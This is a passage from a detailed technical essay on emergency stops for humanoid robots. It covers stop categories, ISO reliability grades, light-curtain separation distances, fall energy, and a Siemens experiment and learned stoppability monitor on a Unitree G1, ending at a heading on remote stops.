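Suppose a warehouse company is choosing between two new humanoids. One is made in China and kneels before cutting its power when someone presses the stop button. The other is made in Ohio, mostly from American parts, and falls over when stopped. Under the FCC's listing, the Chinese robot cannot go on sale without an exemption, while the Ohio robot can receive authorization as usual. If the Ohio robot broke a worker's leg, only the workplace and liability rules would apply.

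The listing could still affect how robots can be stopped, because the FCC's definition covers only robots with a network connection. This gives foreign makers some reason to build humanoids that work offline, which would keep them off the Covered List but make them impossible to disable remotely. A state that required remote disabling would be requiring a feature that might help put a foreign robot on the federal list.

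A maker could keep a robot outside the definition and still stop it remotely by fitting only a radio link slower than the threshold of 200 kilobits per second. A stop command contains so little data that a slow link is enough. But the robot would lose the faster connection that many humanoids use for remote supervision.

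## How an emergency stop works on ordinary machines

American law mostly leaves the design of a robot's emergency stop to its maker. Engineers settled the main principles for ordinary machinery long ago, and a legal requirement for robots would probably start from them. One example is a machine that folds cardboard boxes in a packaging plant. It is bolted to the floor and fenced on three sides. The operator loads cardboard through the open side, which has a light curtain across it and a red stop button on a post beside it.

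### From the button to the motor

A stop signal passes through three stages: detection, evaluation and reaction.

A stop begins at the button or the light curtain. The button contains two electrical contacts that carry current until someone presses it, which forces both contacts open and interrupts the current. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so damage to the wiring stops the machine instead of disabling the button without anyone noticing. The light curtain switches off two output signals as soon as something blocks one of its beams.

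In the evaluation stage, a safety controller, which is an industrial computer designed to check itself for faults, reads the paired signals. It triggers a stop if either signal disappears. If only one disappears, the controller also registers a fault, because a working button opens both contacts together.

The reaction stage cuts the power. The motor's supply runs through two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring. To stop the machine, the controller turns off the electromagnets and the springs pull the switches open. The contactors are wired in series, so either one can cut the power if the other's contacts have welded together.

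The electronics respond quickly. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a test cell around a humanoid and reported its timings in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The light curtain took 11 milliseconds to respond, the controller's input module took 4 to 10, and the controller itself took 15 to 40. If the folding machine needs 0.3 seconds to stop, most of that time goes to slowing its moving parts.

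### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The American counterpart, the National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 79, uses the same three. Its current edition is NFPA (2024).

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. The folding machine stops this way when its contactors open. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to NFPA 79?* calls this an "uncontrolled stop" because the machine coasts until friction or a brake halts it. Coasting can be dangerous, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of the area until the machine stops.

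A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* gives the example of an electronic drive that slows the motor along a set ramp and then switches off its output. This kind of stop suits machines with a lot of momentum. A heavy printing roller might coast for 20 seconds without power but stop in two if its motor brakes it.

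A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on. J. B. Titus, a Siemens manager quoted in Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006), described a stamping press that finishes its cycle and then waits. A Universal Robots arm in a category 2 stop stays on its planned path as it slows and keeps its drives powered afterward, according to the manufacturer's *Stop Categories*.

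An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. Category 2 is not acceptable because it leaves the motors powered, so a software fault or stray command could restart the machine while someone's hand is inside.

Until 2002, the American standard NFPA 79 allowed only category 0 for emergency stops. According to Automation World, a sudden loss of power can throw a machine's parts out of step with one another, and their momentum can cause an injury or make one worse. The 2002 revision permitted category 1 and let makers connect emergency stops through safety controllers and networks. The standard has therefore reflected the view for more than 20 years that cutting power immediately is not always the safest way to stop.

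The draft revisions for the next edition (NFPA, 2025) would add legged robots to a list of examples and name batteries among the on-board power sources that need a disconnect switch. They would also keep a ban on using flat switches or on-screen icons as emergency stops, so a factory humanoid that people could stop only through a tablet app would not comply.

### The rules for an emergency stop

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, and its current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025. The standard covers all machines except those that people hold or operate by hand and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Its main rules are as follows:

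- The stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, and a person must be able to trigger it with a single action.
- It must override every other function, but without interfering with protective functions such as one that releases a trapped person.
- It must stay in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and no start command may work in the meantime.
- Resetting it must not restart the machine. It may only allow someone to give a separate start command.
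- It must stop dangerous movement without creating additional hazards and without anyone having to do anything further.

A stop button on a factory machine usually stays down after someone presses it. ISO (2006) made this mechanical latching mandatory, along with a manual reset. Suppose a worker presses the button on a folding machine because a colleague's sleeve is caught. If the button sprang back and the machine restarted, the colleague would be in more danger than before, because both workers would think the machine had stopped.

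Each emergency stop button normally has to stop the whole machine. ISO allows a button to cover only part of a production line if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people must be able to tell which part it covers. A button's coverage is harder to make clear when several identical robots share an aisle with a single wall button.

The standard also requires a design that lets people press the button without first thinking about the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague in trouble has perhaps a second to act, too little time to work out which way a load might swing. The designer has to work this out in advance so that pressing the button is always the right decision.

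Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements guards and other safety functions but may not replace them, because a person may press it too late. If a colleague takes one second to notice the danger and hit the button, a hand reaching into the machine at two meters per second could travel two meters in that time. The button is a backup for emergencies that fences and light curtains fail to prevent. A law that required only a stop button would leave the main protection optional.

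Under the standard, an emergency stop also does not count as a way to prevent an unexpected start, and OSHA likewise does not accept one as a lockout. For industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 refers makers to ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 and has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops.

### How engineers grade reliability

A stop button that has never failed in a test might still fail on the day someone needs it. ISO 13849-1, the main international standard on the reliability of machine safety controls, gives engineers a way to estimate how likely that is. They consider four things:

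- **Redundancy.** With two contactors in place of one, a single welded contact cannot keep the motor running. The standard calls the type of arrangement a "category", which has nothing to do with the stop categories.
- **Component life.** Engineers estimate how long each part will last before it fails dangerously. For a contactor, this depends on how many times it can switch before it wears out and what share of its failures would leave the power on.
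- **Fault detection.** A welded contactor does no immediate harm if the other one still works, but a second failure would leave the machine with no way to cut the power. The controller therefore checks that both contactors opened after each stop, and blocks a restart if one did not. "Diagnostic coverage" is the share of dangerous failures that such checks detect.
- **Common causes.** Heat, vibration or a voltage surge could destroy both contactors together. The standard has a checklist of precautions against this, such as separating the wiring, and a redundant design must score at least 65 points on it.

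The last item limits how much duplication can improve reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that a contactor fails dangerously once in a million hours and that one such failure in ten also disables its duplicate. Adding the duplicate can then cut the rate of dangerous failures by at most a factor of ten, however good the fault checks are.

These estimates give a single number, the PFHD, which is the probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously, leaving the machine running when it should stop. A fault that stops the machine unnecessarily interrupts production but does not count toward the PFHD. The standard then converts the PFHD into a performance level (PL) from a to e.

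| Performance level | PFHD must be below | Equivalent to one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | about 14 months |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The times in the last column are for a machine that runs day and night. The risk assessment determines which level a machine needs, based on how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 10218 requires level d for an industrial robot's most critical functions.

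### A worked example from Siemens

Ding and colleagues, who all work at Siemens, report the figures from one of the company's application examples. In this emergency stop, a button, a safety controller and two contactors perform a category 0 stop, much like the one on the folding machine. The PFHD of the whole stop is the sum of the figures for its three stages, because a dangerous failure in any of them is enough to keep the machine running.

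| Stage | Equipment | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stop button | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years of continuous running. That meets level e, which allows more than 13 times as many failures. At one failure per 136 million hours, a machine running nonstop for 20 years has about a 1 in 780 chance of a dangerous failure, and a company with 1,000 such machines should expect one roughly every 15 years. Such a failure hurts someone only if they need the stop before anyone discovers the fault.

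The controller accounts for about two-thirds of the total, although it has no moving parts to wear out. The contactors contribute only about a fifth because there are two of them and the checks detect at least 99% of their dangerous failures.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Siemens also rated the same equipment under IEC 62061, which uses a different calculation. The contactors' figure came out five times as high and the button's just over an eighth as high, for a total of 12.4 × 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous failure in about 9,200 years. Both results earn a high grade, level e under ISO 13849-1 and safety integrity level 3 under IEC 62061, the highest that standard uses. The grade is therefore more trustworthy than the number of years. Both calculations apply only to these components, so the maker of another machine would have to redo them with its own parts.

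The failure rates of the stages add up, so one weak part can lower the level of the whole stop. If Siemens replaced the contactors with a device that failed dangerously once in 500,000 hours, the whole stop would fail dangerously about once in 57 years and drop from level e to level c. A better button or controller could not raise it back to level e. If nobody knew the device's failure rate, engineers could not calculate a level for the stop.

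### How far away the light curtain must be

A perfectly reliable stop is still useless if the operator's hand reaches the blades before they stop. The light curtain must therefore stand far enough from the danger for the machine to stop first. Engineers traditionally calculate the minimum distance with this formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance in millimeters from the curtain to the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when something breaks a beam until the machine is safe. C allows for how far a hand can slip between the beams before it blocks one. For a curtain that can detect objects 40 mm wide or smaller, C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the width in millimeters of the smallest object it reliably detects.

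Suppose the folding machine stops in 0.3 seconds and its curtain detects anything at least 30 mm wide. The calculation starts with K at 2,000 mm per second, the speed of a reaching hand:

2,000 × 0.3 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 600 + 128 = 728 mm

If the result is more than 500 mm, the engineer may use walking speed instead, which is 1,600 mm per second:

1,600 × 0.3 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 480 + 128 = 608 mm

The curtain must therefore be at least 608 mm, or about two feet, from the blades. The reason for the lower speed is that nobody can reach that far without also moving their body. If the second calculation gives less than 500 mm, the engineer has to round up to 500.

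This formula comes from ISO 13855. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), keeps both speeds but changes the notation. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new version as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. DDS replaces C and also covers reaching over or under the curtain. Z is an extra allowance for factors such as measurement errors and fading brakes. If the operator cannot reach around the folding machine's curtain and no extra allowance applies, the distance is still 608 mm.

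The choice of curtain makes a large difference. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the reaching distances for coarser detection. The table uses those distances for the same machine, again with no extra allowance.

| Smallest object detected | What can pass through first | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 mm | Nothing that adds to the distance | 500 mm |
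| 30 mm | Part of a hand (128 mm) | 608 mm |
| 55 mm | A hand and forearm (388 mm) | 868 mm |
| 70 mm | An outstretched arm (850 mm) | 1,330 mm |

Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the required distance. If worn brakes lengthened the folding machine's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the curtain would need to be 928 mm away. If it were left at its original distance, the operator could reach the moving blades even though the curtain still worked. Pilz advises measuring the stopping time ten times and using the longest result.

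The 2024 edition also covers machines that move toward the person. The engineer has to increase the separation by the distance the machine travels before it stops. For example, a cart moving at one meter per second that takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake steadily to a halt travels 200 mm, so the separation has to be 200 mm greater.

ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall toward a machine, and it applies only to protecting people aged 14 or older. A distance that is right for a packaging plant may therefore be too short in a shop where a child can run up to a robot.

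### The assumption that a machine without power is harmless

All these methods assume that a machine can no longer hurt anyone once its power is off and it has stopped moving, a property Ding and colleagues call "fail-passive." Category 0 and category 1 stops both end with the power off. The contactors' excellent reliability figure measures only how reliably they open a circuit, not what the machine does afterward. The separation distance only has to keep people away until the danger is over, which is normally when the machine stops.

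Engineers already exempt individual parts from an emergency stop. Cutting power to an electromagnet that is holding a steel plate would drop the plate, so ISO 13850 notes that magnets and brakes may have to keep working during the stop. The stop can still cut power to the motors.

The assumption holds for the folding machine, which needs neither electricity nor software to stay at rest. It therefore also stays safe through a blackout, a crashed controller or a cut cable. Its safety after a stop depends only on the power staying off, so engineers can rate the whole emergency stop by how reliably it opens a switch.

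## Why cutting the power can make a humanoid dangerous, and what can be done instead

A stop that makes a folding machine harmless could make a walking humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button. Ding and colleagues, the Siemens engineers who published the reliability figures for an ordinary emergency stop, call this difference the "fail-passive gap".

Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety-equipment company FORT Robotics, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a humanoid's fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. His company would benefit if customers wanted more elaborate stops, but simple physics supports his argument.

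### How hard a humanoid falls

The energy released in a fall depends on the robot's mass and on how far its center of mass drops:

E = m × g × h

E is the energy in joules, m is the mass in kilograms, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 meters per second squared) and h is the drop in meters.

Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists the humanoid Atlas at 90 kilograms and 1.9 meters tall, but not the height of its center of mass. A standing person's center of mass is at roughly 55% of their height. If Atlas is similar, its center of mass is about 1.05 meters above the floor when it stands and perhaps 0.15 meters when it lies flat, a drop of 0.9 meters:

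90 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 795 joules

If a 90-kilogram humanoid loses power and its center of mass drops about 0.9 meters, the fall releases about as much energy as dropping a 20-kilogram sack of cement from four meters. A 10-centimeter error in the estimated drop changes the result by about 11%. Walking at one meter per second would add only 45 joules, but a 30-kilogram load held a meter above the floor could add almost 300.

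The Chinese company Unitree says its G1, a smaller humanoid, weighs about 35 kilograms and is 1.32 meters tall. The same method gives about 215 joules for the G1, just over a quarter of the figure for Atlas. Most of the published stopping experiments described below used a G1, which is much less dangerous than Atlas when it falls.

Much of this energy would go into the floor and the robot itself rather than the person. But most humanoids have hard shells, which concentrate the force on a small area. Prather and Keller found only two companies, 1X and Clone, whose humanoids were not covered in metal, carbon fiber or hard plastic. They also warn that a falling robot could trap a toddler or an older person underneath. A robot without power could not get up, so someone would have to lift it off.

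Bystanders have little time to move when a humanoid loses power and falls. A rigid pole as tall as Atlas, starting from a lean of five degrees, takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor, and its top lands at about 7.5 meters per second (17 miles per hour). A robot with limp joints would fold at the knees and could come down sooner.

### Stopping in the middle of a step

Keeping the power on does not let a walking robot stop instantly. Its body is already moving forward, and it has to put a foot far enough ahead to stop that movement. Engineers call the right spot the "capture point". In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on top of a light leg, the capture point's distance ahead of the center of mass is:

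d = v × √(z / g)

Here v is the walking speed and z is the height of the center of mass. For a robot of Atlas's size, d is about 33 centimeters at one meter per second and 65 centimeters at two meters per second.

The robot can stop without another step only if the capture point lies within its support polygon, the area under and between its feet. When both feet are down, one in front of the other, the polygon stretches from the back heel to the front toes and may well include the capture point. When one foot is in the air, the polygon is only the sole of the other foot, and a capture point 33 centimeters ahead of the body is probably beyond the toes. The robot then has to finish its step before it can stand still, and it may not have room if a worker is crouching in front of it.

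Ding and colleagues conclude that the time a humanoid needs to stop depends on when in its step the command arrives, so safety distances have to be based on the worst moment. They also point out that braking too hard can make the robot fall. A faster stop is generally safer on a folding machine, but on a humanoid this is true only up to the point where the balance controller can no longer keep the robot upright.

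### The Siemens experiment

Ding and colleagues built a work cell to find out how much of a humanoid's stop function could be certified with existing methods. A G1 humanoid carried a one-inch cube between two points along a conveyor in a 3-by-1.5-meter space. The conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

The equipment outside the robot was conventional. When someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop message by radio. Software on the robot then signaled the walking controller to keep the robot standing still. The robot could start again only after a person had cleared the area and confirmed the reset on a screen. The team used no contactors to cut the motors' power because it wanted the robot to end up standing and balanced.

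| Stage of the stop | Time in milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Settings |
| Safety controller responds | 15–40 | Measured |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39, with a limit of 192 | Measured; limit from settings |
| Robot's software processes the message | 5–20 | Measured |
| Robot comes to rest | 300–1,000 | Measured on video |

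The limit of 192 milliseconds comes from a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop if no valid message arrives in time. If the radio delay reaches that limit, the stop takes about 1.27 seconds in total. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which matches the 1.12 seconds given by the slowest measured radio delay, but a worst-case calculation should allow for the longest delay the system tolerates. The robot's own movement accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 1.27 seconds, so faster sensors or radios could not shorten the stop much.

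The team then tested what happened when the robot lost its connection while moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired link behind it and stopped the safety controller, testing each failure three times. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

Twelve successes are encouraging but too few to show that falls are rare. A robot that fell in 22% of such stops would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 12 trials without falling. A lost connection involves only the watchdog and the robot's own reaction, which, according to the table, should together take no more than about 1.2 seconds. The slowest trial took slightly longer, so the robot may sometimes need more than the listed one second to come to rest.

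Ding and colleagues also planned 20 to 30 trials each of other situations, such as a person entering while the robot walked or picked up the cube. They left the results on reliability and stopping distance to a later study. The published trials also do not show how the robot performed at different moments in a step, even though Ding and colleagues consider that timing very important.

### How far away people would have to stay

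The stopping times determine how far the light curtain must be from the robot. Ding and colleagues use the same separation formula as for ordinary machines but do not give a distance for their cell. With a person approaching at the standard walking speed of 1,600 millimeters per second and a curtain that detects objects 30 millimeters wide, the two totals give:

1,600 × 1.12 + 128 = 1,920 mm

1,600 × 1.273 + 128 ≈ 2,165 mm

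The folding machine stops in 0.3 seconds, so it needs to be only 608 millimeters from the curtain. The G1 needs about 1.9 meters, or 2.2 with the longer stopping time, and its cell measures only 3 by 1.5 meters. If the curtain ran along one of the cell's long sides, no point inside would be far enough away. If it ran along a short side, the robot would have to stay in the farthest 1.1 meters, or 0.8 with the longer stopping time. The company could instead place the curtain outside the cell, but it would then need to keep the extra floor space empty.

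These distances assume the robot does not move toward the curtain. If it walked that way at half a meter per second for the full 1.27 seconds, it would cover another 0.6 meters. Ding and colleagues deal with this by limiting the robot's route and speed. A fall is harder to allow for. If the robot toppled toward the curtain, its head could land 1.3 meters from its feet, which would raise the required distance to about 3.5 meters, more than the length of the cell.

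### Why the robot's reaction has no reliability figure

Siemens could rate its ordinary emergency stop because the last stage was a pair of contactors with known failure rates. In the G1 cell, the radio link and the robot's balance software replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for that combination, so engineers cannot calculate a PFHD (the hourly probability of a dangerous failure) for the whole stop, however good the light curtain and safety controller are.

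The failure rate of balance software is hard to estimate. The G1's walking controller is proprietary, so nobody outside Unitree can easily check how it responds to faults. Many newer humanoids use a neural network controller that developers train in simulation, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) describes. A contactor's maker can estimate its failure rate by switching thousands of samples on and off until they wear out. That method doesn't work for a neural network, because it fails when it meets a situation it cannot handle, such as a hard push or a motor that has reached its limit, rather than from wear.

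Another obstacle is that the robot receives the stop message on an ordinary computer, not one designed and rated for safety functions. Ding and colleagues put standard industrial control software on that computer, which makes its connection to the walking controller easier to examine but does not make the computer more reliable.

The usual safety grades would be demanding for a humanoid, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a robot runs day and night, people or sensors stop it ten times a day, and it falls once in every 10,000 stops, or about once every 2.7 years. If each fall counts as a dangerous failure, the stop function would reach only performance level a, the lowest grade. To reach level d, the grade for an industrial robot's most critical functions, the robot could fall no more than once in about 417,000 stops. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take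 about 1.25 million stops without a fall.

A contactor only has to open to cut the power, but balance software must keep working for as long as the robot stands. Atlas's battery lasts about four hours in typical use, so even a robot that balances perfectly must sit down or be supported before the battery runs out.

The stop categories do not fit well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, which ends with the power off. But if the G1 stays powered to keep its balance, its stop is closer to category 2, which the standards do not accept for an emergency stop. The robot would have to lower itself and then cut its power to meet the existing rule.

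### Predicting whether a stop will work

A fallback controller is software that takes over when a stop is triggered and brings the robot to a safe posture. It may succeed from one position and fail from another. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tried to predict which positions are which. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, defined the following probability:

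V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, starting from state x, reaches the safe posture within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving too far

The state x describes the robot at one instant, including its pose and movement. A state counts as "stoppable" if V(x) is at or above a chosen threshold. Whether a state is stoppable depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller would make more states stoppable.

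Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a machine with so many joints, and finding it by experiment would mean letting an expensive robot fall over and over. The team therefore trained a neural network, which they call a monitor, to estimate it:

1. A G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it, while a computer recorded its states.
2. A simulator started from a selection of these states and ran the fallback controller, which tried to bring the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position.
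3. The simulator labeled each state as safe if the robot reached that stance, or unsafe if it fell or hit something.
4. The monitor learned to predict the labels.
5. The team found the kinds of states where the monitor made the largest errors, collected more examples of them and trained it again.

The last step reduced the data needed to train the monitor. With 7,339 labeled states, the monitor detected 87.9% of the unstoppable states in simulation. A monitor trained on a similar number of evenly selected states detected 78.3%, and it took 12,564 such states to reach 89.2%.

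Most of the failures were collisions with the conveyor rather than falls. The fallback controller had no information about the conveyor, so the robot's arms or upper body could hit it while the legs stood still. The risk was therefore highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object and low while it walked. This matters for factories because a robot can stay balanced during a stop and still crush someone's hand against a conveyor. But it also makes the results less informative about stopping mid-step.

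The monitor became less accurate when the team increased floor friction in simulation. Hard braking could then tip the robot over the edges of its feet, a kind of failure that was new to the monitor, and the share of unstoppable states it detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A company that moved its robot from polished concrete to rubber matting might therefore need to test the monitor again.

The team could make the monitor more cautious by changing its threshold. The table shows three results and what they would mean for 1,000 states, assuming 300 are unstoppable, which is close to the share in the team's data.

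| Test | Unstoppable states caught | Stoppable states recognized | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strictest setting | 99.4% | 62.1% | 2 | 266 |
| Simulation, middle setting | 94.1% | 93.6% | 18 | 45 |
| Real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% | 18 | 210 |

Sun and colleagues designed the monitor to trigger a stop by itself before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop safely. Under the strictest setting, it would wrongly flag 38% of the states from which the robot can stop safely, so the robot might rarely finish a task. The middle setting is much more practical but misses about nine times as many dangerous states.

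The test on the real robot used only five runs. The team also labeled states recorded on the robot by replaying them in the simulator, so the result does not measure how often real emergency stops succeeded. If the simulator misjudged how the robot's feet would slip, for example, the labels would contain the same mistake.

### The claim to meet SIL 2

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the second-lowest of four reliability grades, because it can catch more than 99% of unstoppable states. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, a SIL 2 safety function that is needed no more than once a year must fail less than one time in 100. One that is needed more often or works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

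The 99% argument resembles the first definition, but the second applies because the monitor is meant to check a working robot continuously. At the strictest setting, it misses about one unstoppable state in 160. If the robot entered one such state every hour, the monitor would miss one about every 160 hours, which is about 6,200 times the rate of dangerous failures that SIL 2 allows. Some misses would be harmless because nobody was nearby or the robot didn't need to stop at that moment, but probably not enough to make up for such a large difference. The robot in the experiment also entered unstoppable states whenever it picked something up or put it down, which a working robot could do more than once an hour.

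The result for the real robot would not meet even the easier definition, because the monitor missed about one in 17 unstoppable states. A SIL also accounts for hardware faults and how carefully engineers developed and checked the software, which prediction accuracy does not measure. A monitor with perfect test results could still fail if its computer froze or a camera sent it old images.

The paper on the Siemens cell, published in August 2026, five months after the one on the monitor, takes a more cautious and much better supported position. Ding, Cui and Wang, who also worked on the monitor, and their co-authors write that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument, because it learns from data.

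The monitor could still be useful during development. If it showed that the robot could not stop safely while reaching over a conveyor, an engineer could move the conveyor or change the path of the arms. Sun and colleagues also suggest a second controller that would move the robot back to a state where it can stop safely, then stop it. That might prevent a collision, but the robot would take longer to stop after someone pressed the button.

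### Other ways to make a stopped robot safe

A stop can end with the robot standing still or in some other state. The main alternatives to standing still differ in what happens if the power later fails and in how much they limit the robot's work.

| Approach | If the power fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | The robot falls | Battery and software must keep working |
| Kneel or sit | It stays down if it has already reached the floor | A slower stop that needs clear floor |
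| Lock the joints | It holds its pose but may topple | Extra weight, and a person may be stuck in its grip |
| Fall in a controlled way | It may fall without control | A hard impact with the floor |
| Use a wide wheeled base | It normally stays upright | No stairs or high steps |
| Keep people away | It may fall, but on nobody | Extra space and less shared work |

Kneeling or sitting comes closest to a conventional stop, because the robot can cut its power once it is down. Any later fall from that position would also involve much less energy. Unitree lists the G1 at 69 centimeters tall when folded, about half its standing height. But if the power fails halfway down, the robot drops the rest of the way, and even a normal descent could pin the foot of someone standing close.

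Joint brakes would not keep a two-legged robot from tipping over, but they make more sense on a four-legged one. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a Newsweek story republished by ChinaTechNews.com, describes a four-legged robot that the California company Satyress is developing. The company says fail-safe brakes and pin locks immobilize the robot if its systems fail. The robot would probably stay upright if it locked with three or four feet on level ground, but it would fall if it locked in the middle of a leap.

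Damping is a gentler alternative to locking. The joints resist movement without holding a position, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean company, uses this method for the emergency stop on its four-legged RBQ robot. The company warns that the robot may lose its posture and settle to the ground, and its *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users to allow for a stopping distance of up to about one meter on flat ground and more on slopes. A two-legged robot would have farther to sink and could still tip sideways.

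Prather and Keller suggest that a robot could try to direct an unavoidable fall away from people, but this becomes difficult with people on both sides. Researchers have studied controlled falling since at least 2002, but Ding and colleagues note that the goal has been to keep robots upright or limit the damage from a fall, not to certify a stop. A movement that protects the robot's arm could still injure a bystander, for example if the robot's shoulder hits their knee.

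Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points, a low center of gravity, airbags and overhead gantries. Padding spreads the impact over a longer distance, though the energy of the fall stays the same. If an airbag lets the robot come to rest over 20 centimeters instead of 2, the average force is about one-tenth as large. An overhead gantry can catch the robot even when its battery and software both fail, but only in the area the gantry covers.

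A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem because the robot normally stays where it is when the power is cut. Ordinary contactors can cut the power, and engineers can calculate a reliability grade. The robot can still tip over if it brakes hard with a heavy load held high, and on a ramp it needs brakes that work without power. In a warehouse with level floors, these problems are much easier to solve than keeping a two-legged robot upright. The case for legs is stronger where the robot has to climb stairs or step over things.

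Keeping people away is the most reliable option for a two-legged robot today, because if nobody is within reach, it does not matter whether the robot stands, sits or falls. However, a technician still has to go in when something breaks.

A careful design would combine several of these methods. The robot could first stop upright, which is quickest, then kneel once the floor around it was clear, and finally cut its own power. Damped joints could slow its collapse if the battery failed partway through, and a fence or sensor could keep people out of range until it was down. The power would be off at the end, as the emergency-stop rules require, but the robot would depend on uncertified balance software for the first few seconds.

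### What makers document about their own stops

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the company's two-legged robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed.

Agility later moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting the power. The robot also stops this way if it loses its connection. Staff can stop it with a handheld pendant too. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the robot has an emergency stop button and that its safety controller supports functions at performance level d.

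That grade may not apply to the whole stop. The safety controller can reliably determine that Digit must halt, but the legs still have to bring the robot to a position where it can lose power without falling. Agility's account does not describe that position or give a failure rate for reaching it. The company did not consider the improvements enough to protect people working around Digit, and it has kept every humanoid it has deployed behind physical barriers.

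Agility wants its fifth-generation Digit to work without those barriers, using an onboard NVIDIA computer to detect people. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Physical AI Full stack safety* reports that the two companies will check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity in an NVIDIA laboratory before a third party gives final certification. Detecting people earlier would give Digit more time to stop but would not make the stop itself more reliable.

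Boston Dynamics gives more detail about its four-legged robot Spot than about the humanoid Atlas. Its programming guide *E-Stop Service* describes two ways for Spot's software to stop the robot. "CUT" removes power from the motors immediately, while "SETTLE_THEN_CUT" makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt loss of power makes Spot drop, and encourages programmers to use the gentler option where possible. An immediate cut is still useful if, for example, Spot's leg is crushing someone's hand, because waiting for the robot to sit could make the injury worse.

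Boston Dynamics says Atlas detects people and pauses when someone comes within a certain radius. The robot also has padding and few places where its joints could pinch a finger. The company does not specify the radius in its product announcement or specification sheet, or explain what Atlas does if someone presses an emergency stop or the power fails. Those details matter more for Atlas than for the G1 because a falling Atlas could release nearly four times as much energy.

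Some smaller humanoids have much cruder stops. The *Shutdown Guide* for the X2, a robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot, instructs operators to switch directly to "zero-torque mode" in an emergency. In this mode the motors apply no force, which affects balance in much the same way as cutting the power. For an ordinary shutdown, the guide recommends at least two operators and tells them to hold the robot by its rear handle or rest its back against a chair, but there may be no time to do either in an emergency.

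To stop Unitree's R1 humanoid, the operator has to hold down two buttons on a handheld controller for more than five seconds, according to the *R1 User Manual* written by MYBOTSHOP, a distributor. A person walking at the speed used in the separation formula would cover eight meters in five seconds. The procedure is also hard to reconcile with ISO 13850, which requires a single action that takes no thought.

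## Stopping a robot from a distance

Someone three aisles away can't reach a stop button on a humanoid's back, and anyone who presses it has to stand beside a machine that may be about to fall. A wireless stop avoids both problems, but the radio message can arrive late or not at all, and someone unauthorized might send it.

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes robots that moved only while an operator held down a button on a remote control. In early tests, a robot could go out of range just before the stop command reached it, and its motor controller would keep carrying out the last command it had received. The paper concludes that software alone was not enough and that the motor controller itself needed a watchdog timer to stop the robot when messages cease.

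### Handheld stops, site-wide stops and remote disabling

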